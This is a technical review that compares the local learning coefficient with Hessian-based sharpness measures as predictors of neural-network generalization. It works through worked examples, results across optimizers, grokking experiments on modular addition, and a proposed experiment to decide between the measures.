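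Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct class 5 higher than the other class on a typical training example, and 2 lower on a test example that it gets wrong. Doubling all the output scores doesn't change any classification, but it changes the loss and the curvature.

| | Original scores | Doubled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training example | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| Loss on the misclassified test example | 2.13 | 4.02 |
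| Adaptive Hessian trace on the training example (original = 1) | 1 | 0.03 |
| Training loss after a perturbation that reverses a lead of 5 to a deficit of 2, or 10 to 4 | 2.13 | 4.02 |

The generalization gap nearly doubles while the trace falls by about 97%. Finite-scale sharpness rises with the gap because a large perturbation causes the network to misclassify some training examples, and high confidence makes the loss on those examples large. The function norm also doubles, so both measures may predict generalization partly because they measure confidence.

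*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* contains a similar case in real networks. One optimizer had by far the widest gap in loss, 0.52 to 0.58 compared with 0.18 to 0.32 for the others, but its test error was no higher than Adam's. Tests of the LLC should therefore report the gap in both loss and accuracy.

In an ordinary statistical model, curvature enters the free energy through the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant (the product of its eigenvalues). *Rényi Sharpness* reports correlations of −0.20 to −0.61 between this logarithm and the generalization gap across six image-classification tasks. This measure also has the wrong sign, since networks with higher curvature tended to have smaller gaps.

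### Finite-scale sharpness beside the LLC estimator

The finite-scale trace and λ̂ both average the rise in loss after a random change to the weights. They differ in the distribution of those changes and in the factor that multiplies the average.

| | Finite-scale trace | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity averaged | Loss at perturbed weights minus loss at trained weights | The same |
| Source of the perturbed weights | Gaussian noise that ignores the loss | Random walk that favors low loss |
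| Typical movement of one weight | σ times its own size | About 1/√γ in flat directions, less in steep ones |
| Multiplier | 1/σ² | nβ |
| Value on a quadratic loss | Half the adaptive Hessian trace | ½·Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ) |
| Effect of rescaling between layers | None | Depends on γ and nβ |

When nβ is close to zero, the sampler only adds Gaussian noise, so λ̂/(nβ) is the average rise in loss under that noise, whatever the shape of the loss. This average is the same as the finite-scale trace, apart from the scaling by weight size and the constant multiplier.

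Raising nβ makes the sampler avoid the weight changes that raise the loss most. With γ = 200, pure noise raises the loss by 0.25 in a direction with curvature 100 and by 0.0025 in a direction with curvature 1, a ratio of 100. With the same γ and nβ = 30, the sampler raises it by 0.016 and 0.0022, a ratio of about 7.

Lau and colleagues' sampler probably moved about as far as Cheng and colleagues' perturbations. In 3,000 steps, a weight in a flat direction moves by about 0.024. A common ResNet18 initialization gives the weights in the widest layers a standard deviation of 0.021, so the movement may have been as large as the weights. If so, λ̂ could have reflected the same large-scale structure that makes finite-scale sharpness a good predictor. But finite-scale sharpness gets much of its signal from perturbations that cause errors, and a sampler with a high nβ avoids these. Cheng and colleagues'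 results therefore support λ̂ only indirectly.

### Within one optimizer and across several

Sharpness has predicted generalization better when only one thing changes. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, raising the batch size from 128 to 8,192 for a Wide-ResNet increased the top eigenvalue from 9.3 to 19.0 and the generalization gap from 0.180 to 0.306. Training losses across these batch sizes agreed to within about 12% on average, so unequal training is unlikely to explain the larger gap. But batch size also changes λ̂ in the expected direction, so this result doesn't favor either measure.

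In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Muon, SGD and Adam, then compared the trained networks within and across optimizers. They defined the generalization gap as training accuracy minus validation accuracy. They measured the top eigenvalue and a worst-case form of adaptive sharpness, which is the largest rise in loss within a neighborhood scaled to the size of the weights.

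With a fixed learning rate and 64 runs per optimizer, both measures rose with the generalization gap within each optimizer. Correlations were 0.27 to 0.49 for the top eigenvalue and 0.45 to 0.69 for adaptive sharpness, which therefore accounted for 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap. When the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does in practice, the correlation disappeared.

The measures did not carry over from one optimizer to another, as the averages for adaptive sharpness show.

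| Optimizer | Fixed learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| SGD | 2.06 | 0.32 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 0.56 |

Muon has the flattest solutions in the first column and the sharpest in the second, but the average gap stayed between 4 and 8 percentage points for every optimizer under both schedules. With the falling learning rate, Muon also had the highest validation accuracy, at 94% compared with 92% for SGD and Adam. Čović and colleagues conclude that adaptive sharpness removes much of the bias caused by rescaling but still depends on the optimizer in ways unrelated to the gap.

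The positive correlations may partly reflect unfinished training. With a fixed learning rate, the weights are still fluctuating when training stops. SGD reached only 80% validation accuracy with a fixed rate, compared with 92% when the rate decreased during training. A run that happens to stop at a bad point in these fluctuations could have both a sharper loss and a larger generalization gap.

λ̂ has no better record across optimizers. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's noisy comparison of Adam and SGD even points the wrong way, since the networks with the lower average λ̂ were also the less accurate ones.

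*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* suggests that the Hessian's whole spectrum predicts generalization better than its largest eigenvalue does. For a small network trained on MNIST with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, a measure computed from all the eigenvalues tracked the generalization gap best. The largest value of a related sharpness measure correlated weakly and negatively with the gap. This is mildly encouraging for the LLC, because λ̂ also draws on many eigenvalues.

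### Interventions, proofs and invariance

Experiments that deliberately reduce sharpness provide the most direct support for a link between sharpness and generalization. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) switched from SGD to sharpness-aware minimization for the last few epochs. Sharpness and the generalization gap both dropped nearly as far as when the method ran from the start. Since the networks shared most of their training, differences in early learning can't explain the result.

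However, an intervention can help for reasons other than its effect on the quantity it targets. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that the best-performing networks were typically sharper than the baseline, and that even sharpness-aware minimization could lead to sharper solutions that performed better. More generally, Cheng and colleagues point out that penalizing a quantity in training can be useful even if that quantity doesn't reliably rank finished networks. The same caution applies to Lau and colleagues' training choices.

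A theorem also links sharpness to generalization in a way that holds despite rescaling. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) studies two-layer networks that fit their training data exactly, when the correct output depends on only a few directions of a Gaussian input. Rescaling can make a solution that generalizes badly flatter, but only to a limit. With rectified linear units and n training examples, a class of bad solutions has a Hessian trace at least about √n times the minimum for an exact fit, or roughly 100 times with 10,000 examples. When the labels have little noise and the network can approximate the target well, an exact fit generalizes whenever its trace is within a constant factor of that minimum.

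This theorem concerns only the flattest solutions, so it doesn't imply that the flatter of two ordinary networks will have the smaller generalization gap. Nobody knows the smallest possible trace for a large trained network. Vardhan and colleagues also cite constructed examples with discrete inputs in which some of the flattest solutions fail to generalize.

The LLC's main theoretical advantage is that rescaling cannot change it. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that the estimates are also unaffected by rescaling in practice, though a strong pull toward the trained weights can break this invariance. But λ can still differ between networks that make the same predictions, because it can depend on how a network stores its solution. In the regression problem with three minimizers, A and B give identical outputs on every input and therefore have identical gaps,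 yet λ is 7 at A and 10.5 at B.

*Flatness After All?* (2025) argues that the Hessian's soft rank, with the weight-decay coefficient as the cutoff, is the right flatness measure for predicting the generalization gap, rather than the trace. This soft rank is the same as MacKay's effective dimension. It is also related to learning-coefficient estimates, since on a quadratic loss an ideal sampler with γ/(nβ) equal to the weight-decay coefficient would return exactly half the soft rank.

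That means a γ of about 2.3 for a typical coefficient of 0.0005 and Lau and colleagues' nβ of about 4,600. Their nominal γ of 1 is close to this, but their short chains raised the effective γ to around 1,700. Running longer chains on networks like Cheng and colleagues' 455, and measuring the soft rank and finite-scale sharpness of each, would show whether λ̂ helps predict the generalization gap beyond what those two measures already predict.

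## Do they change when a network suddenly starts to generalize?

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on unseen data only much later, often abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* measured λ̂ and the Hessian trace on the same grokking runs. The two rose and fell together until the networks had generalized, then moved apart, so the experiment doesn't favor either as an early sign of generalization.

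The usual task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers below a prime p and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. It trains on some of the p² possible pairs and is tested on the rest. It can get the training pairs right by memorizing them or by learning a rule that works for every pair.

Grokking is useful here because generalization changes while the network, the data and the training loss stay nearly the same. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) followed 20 networks over a window of 7,500 updates. Test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, while training accuracy stayed at 100% and the training loss varied by less than 8%. They did not measure the LLC or curvature, but falling training loss would be unlikely to explain a large change in either over such a window.

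Their runs also show that test accuracy can lag behind what a network has learned. At intervals, they fitted a new output layer to the network's hidden features, using only the training pairs. The new layer reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. A measure that changes before test accuracy may therefore be responding to features that are already useful, not predicting a later change.

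### Exact coefficients for memorizing and generalizing

Singular learning theory suggests a simple account of grokking. Memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data, but the generalizing one has a lower λ, so the Bayesian posterior puts more weight on it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* acknowledges that this account does not predict when an optimizer will move from one to the other.

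The paper derives exact learning coefficients (λ) for networks with one hidden layer of K units that square their inputs. Each unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Scaling the incoming weights can be offset by scaling the outgoing ones, which leaves the unit's output unchanged, so each unit contributes 3p − 1 independent directions. If all the units are independent, a generalizing solution has λ = K(3p − 1)/2. For memorization, the paper assumes that the hidden weights stay frozen near their random starting values and only the output layer is trained, which gives a λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

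The paper's main experiment uses p = 53 and K = 1,024, which gives these values:

| Solution | λ from the formulas |
|---|---|
| Memorizing, hidden layer frozen | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
| Generalizing, all units independent | 80,896 |

This is the opposite of the predicted order. The paper notes that a trained network may effectively use fewer than K distinct units, which would lower the second value. That value would fall below the top of the memorizing range only if the network used at most 343 of its 1,024 units, and below the whole range only if it used at most 35. The two formulas also count different things, since the first lets only the output weights vary, whereas the sampler moves all the weights.

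The generalizing formula also implies a Hessian of rank 161,792 at this width, which is too high. The 2,809 possible inputs have 53 outputs each, so the loss depends on at most 148,877 numbers, and the Hessian's rank at an exact fit can't exceed that. The training pairs account for about 60,000 of these numbers.

As the formula predicts, λ̂ at the end of training grew linearly with both p and K. However, the upper limit for memorization, pK/2, and the number of parameters also grow linearly with both, so this result can't specifically confirm the generalizing formula. Experiments from 2023 more directly support the idea that memorizing is more complex than generalizing. In those experiments, λ̂ grew linearly with p in networks that generalized, but roughly as p² in networks trained on a random operation, which can only be memorized.

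### Both measures on the same runs

*A Basin-Selection Perspective* trained its main network from 100 random seeds and estimated the Hessian trace with 100 random vectors. It computed λ̂ with the same sampler settings in every run: nβ = 30, γ = 5, a step size of 0.0001, and three chains of 600 draws after 100 burn-in steps.

λ̂ and the trace both peaked before test accuracy rose, and both fell as the networks generalized. Once accuracy had leveled off, λ̂ kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise. The paper's explanation is that weight decay continued to simplify the network while the directions still in use became steeper.

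That is plausible, but as in the regression transformer, changes in the Hessian's eigenvalues alone could make the trace rise while λ̂ falls. At these settings the sampler's cutoff is about 0.17. If 50 eigenvalues rise from 10 to 20 while 200 others shrink from 1 to 0.01, the trace rises from 700 to 1,002, but the λ̂ given by the quadratic formula falls from 110 to 30.

The early peak is also hard to interpret because the published curves are averages over seeds. Networks reach the transition at different times, so averaging blurs the order of events within each run. The averages don't show how many of the 100 runs had a peak in λ̂ before accuracy rose, how many steps earlier it came, or whether λ̂ peaked before the trace did.

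λ̂ followed the onset of generalization in a similar way when the paper varied p, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay. It also scored the severity of grokking as the average difference between training and validation accuracy over the whole run, counting runs that ended below 95% validation accuracy as zero. Higher learning rates lowered the severity as well as the peak in λ̂.

Training speed probably explains part of the link with severity. A network that memorizes at once and generalizes halfway through training has a severity score of about 0.5. If it passed through the same solutions twice as fast, it would score about 0.25. Speed alone wouldn't lower the peak in λ̂, but larger steps can also keep an optimizer out of steep regions. The trace might have had a lower peak for the same reason.

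### Does the change in free energy predict the delay?

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether the free energy, n·L + λ·log n, predicts how long a network takes to grok. The hypothesis borrows from the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to its activation energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition with p = 53 and estimated the LLC of the 168 that grokked, both before and after the transition.

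The logarithm of the delay fell as the measured change in free energy increased, but the fit was poor. Lakkapragada considers the downward slope consistent with the hypothesis. But the paper's formula makes the delay proportional to exp(β·ΔF), so its logarithm should rise with ΔF when the inverse temperature β is positive. Lakkapragada also defines ΔF as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after, but says it is negative, which would mean that grokking raised the free energy. Because the signs conflict and the fit is poor, the result is weak evidence for any relationship.

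The choice of energy is also a problem, because speed in the Arrhenius equation depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work. A second test, on 60 small networks that compress several features into a few dimensions, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

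Lakkapragada also mentions a sine-wave fitting task on which a wide network that memorized had a lower λ̂ than a simple linear model that generalized. The two had different architectures, so this doesn't contradict the account of grokking within one network, but it does mean that the solution with the lower λ̂ isn't always the one that generalizes.

### A dimension computed from the whole spectrum

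*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* tracks the sharpness dimension, which uses every Hessian eigenvalue, during grokking. This measure is based on how the distance between two nearby copies of a network changes during training. With learning rate ρ, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance along eigenvector i by |1 − ρhᵢ|, where hᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The distance shrinks if hᵢ is between 0 and 2/ρ, stays the same if hᵢ equals either value, and grows otherwise.

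To compute the dimension, take the logarithms of these factors and sort them from largest to smallest as ℓ₁, ℓ₂, and so on. Add them up for as long as the total stays at or above zero. If that takes j terms, the sharpness dimension is

j + (ℓ₁ + … + ℓⱼ)/|ℓⱼ₊₁|

For example, with ρ = 0.1 and eigenvalues of 25, 1, 1 and 5, the logarithms are 0.41, −0.11, −0.11 and −0.69. The first three add up to 0.19, and the fourth would make the total negative, so the dimension is 3 + 0.19/0.69, or about 3.28. If every distance shrinks, the dimension is zero. (The full definition also takes the worst case over the region that the optimizer visits and averages over its random choices.)

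λ̂ and the sharpness dimension both depend on many eigenvalues, but flat directions affect them differently. Adding ten completely flat directions to the example raises the sharpness dimension to 13.28 but leaves the rank, the trace and λ unchanged. A fall in sharpness dimension therefore doesn't imply a fall in λ.

The paper reports measurements at 100 checkpoints per run from small networks trained on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs. In two-layer networks, the sharpness dimension correlated with the generalization gap about as well as, or better than, the trace and top eigenvalue, which were less consistent and did worse in one configuration. But these are correlations over time within single runs. After memorization the gap mostly shrinks, so anything else that mostly shrinks will correlate with it, even if the two are unrelated.

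In one of four runs with a three-layer network, the sharpness dimension rose while test accuracy climbed slowly, dropped sharply when accuracy jumped, and rose again once accuracy reached 100%. The other measures, including the trace, fell steadily throughout. A second run showed a similar pattern, and a third showed a sharp drop at the transition. The sharpness dimension marks the moment of grokking more distinctly than the other measures in these runs, but the paper did not estimate the LLC.

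### Is flatness necessary for generalization?

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, make the strongest claim for curvature. They measure relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the loss in a network's last layer with the size of that layer's weights. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution. In two-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic for a million steps, relative flatness, averaged over three seeds, stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply near the start of generalization.

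To make the calculation practical, they use an upper bound, which for one example is

‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · (1 − Σ p_c²)

where W holds the last layer's weights, φ is that layer's input, and p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Like the Hessian trace, the last factor shrinks as the network grows more confident, so the bound can drop for that reason or because the weights have shrunk.

Han and colleagues then tried to prevent flatness by rewarding image classifiers for a high value of the bound. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed near 60%, compared with 78% in ordinary training. When they removed the reward, accuracy recovered to about 78% and the measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9. But they also raised the learning rate, began reducing it on a schedule, and added weight decay, so removing the reward may not be the only cause of the recovery.

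One of the paper's own control experiments is also evidence against the idea that the measure must be low for a network to generalize. With a reward a tenth as strong, the measure still stayed high, but validation accuracy was just under 78%.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that adding the same vector to every class's weights can make the bound on relative flatness arbitrarily large without changing any prediction or the exact relative flatness. Opazo trained five pairs of networks that differed only by such a shift, which made the bound about 100 times higher for one network in each pair. Within each pair, both networks began to generalize at the same step.

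In ordinary networks this redundant part is small. In five image classifiers, it inflated the bound by 10% to 12% at the start of training, and weight decay then removed most of it. A larger concern is that even after Opazo removed the redundant part, the bound on modular addition was still more than 100 times the exact relative flatness. Opazo's attempts to delay grokking by rewarding sharpness were inconclusive, so it is still unknown whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

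### Which measure moves first?

| Measure | Networks | Runs | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ̂ | Squaring units, p = 53 | 100 | Peaks before test accuracy rises, then falls to a plateau |
| Hessian trace | The same | The same 100 | Peaks before test accuracy rises, falls, then rises once accuracy levels off |
| Sharpness dimension | Three layers, p = 97 | 1 of 4 | Rises, drops as accuracy jumps, rises again |
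| Hessian trace | The same | The same run | Falls steadily |
| Relative flatness (upper bound) | Two-layer transformer | 3 | Stays high, then drops near the start of generalization |

Only the first two rows compare the LLC with curvature, and they don't show which changes first. The other rows come from different networks, optimizers and training sets. The table doesn't show that λ̂ gives earlier warning than relative flatness, because even the trace changes differently in the two kinds of network where it appears.

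The size of the changes doesn't settle the question either, because λ̂ depends on the sampler settings and the trace depends on the size of the weights.

### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would compute λ̂, the trace, the top eigenvalue and the full spectrum at every checkpoint of the same runs. This is feasible for modular addition, because small networks can grok it. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* computed every eigenvalue for an image classifier with 12,960 parameters, and the two-layer networks in its grokking experiments are of similar size.

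Researchers would first hold the sampler settings fixed and find when each measure changes direction in each run, relative to the step where test accuracy passes 50%. If neither measure tended to change first, λ̂ would rarely change before the trace in more than about 60 of 100 runs. Researchers should also record when a refitted output layer succeeds, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did, to see whether an early change happens when useful features form.

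They would then repeat the estimates on the same checkpoints with γ at, say, 0.5, 5, 50 and 500, which moves the cutoff from about 0.017 to 17 when nβ is 30. Each setting would need chains long enough for the samples to spread out along flat directions, which takes about 20,000 steps at γ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.0001. The existing chains have 700 steps each. If λ̂ led at only one setting, its lead would come from eigenvalues of a particular size. If λ̂ led at every setting, but the value computed from the measured spectrum with the quadratic formula did not, λ̂ would reflect something that the Hessian does not capture.

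The experiment also needs networks that memorize but never generalize. Lakkapragada's 332 runs that didn't grok could have included some, and training on a random operation would guarantee them. If λ̂ and the trace also peaked and fell in those networks, then the fall in networks that do generalize would more likely come from weight decay acting after the network has fitted its data than from the switch to a generalizing solution.
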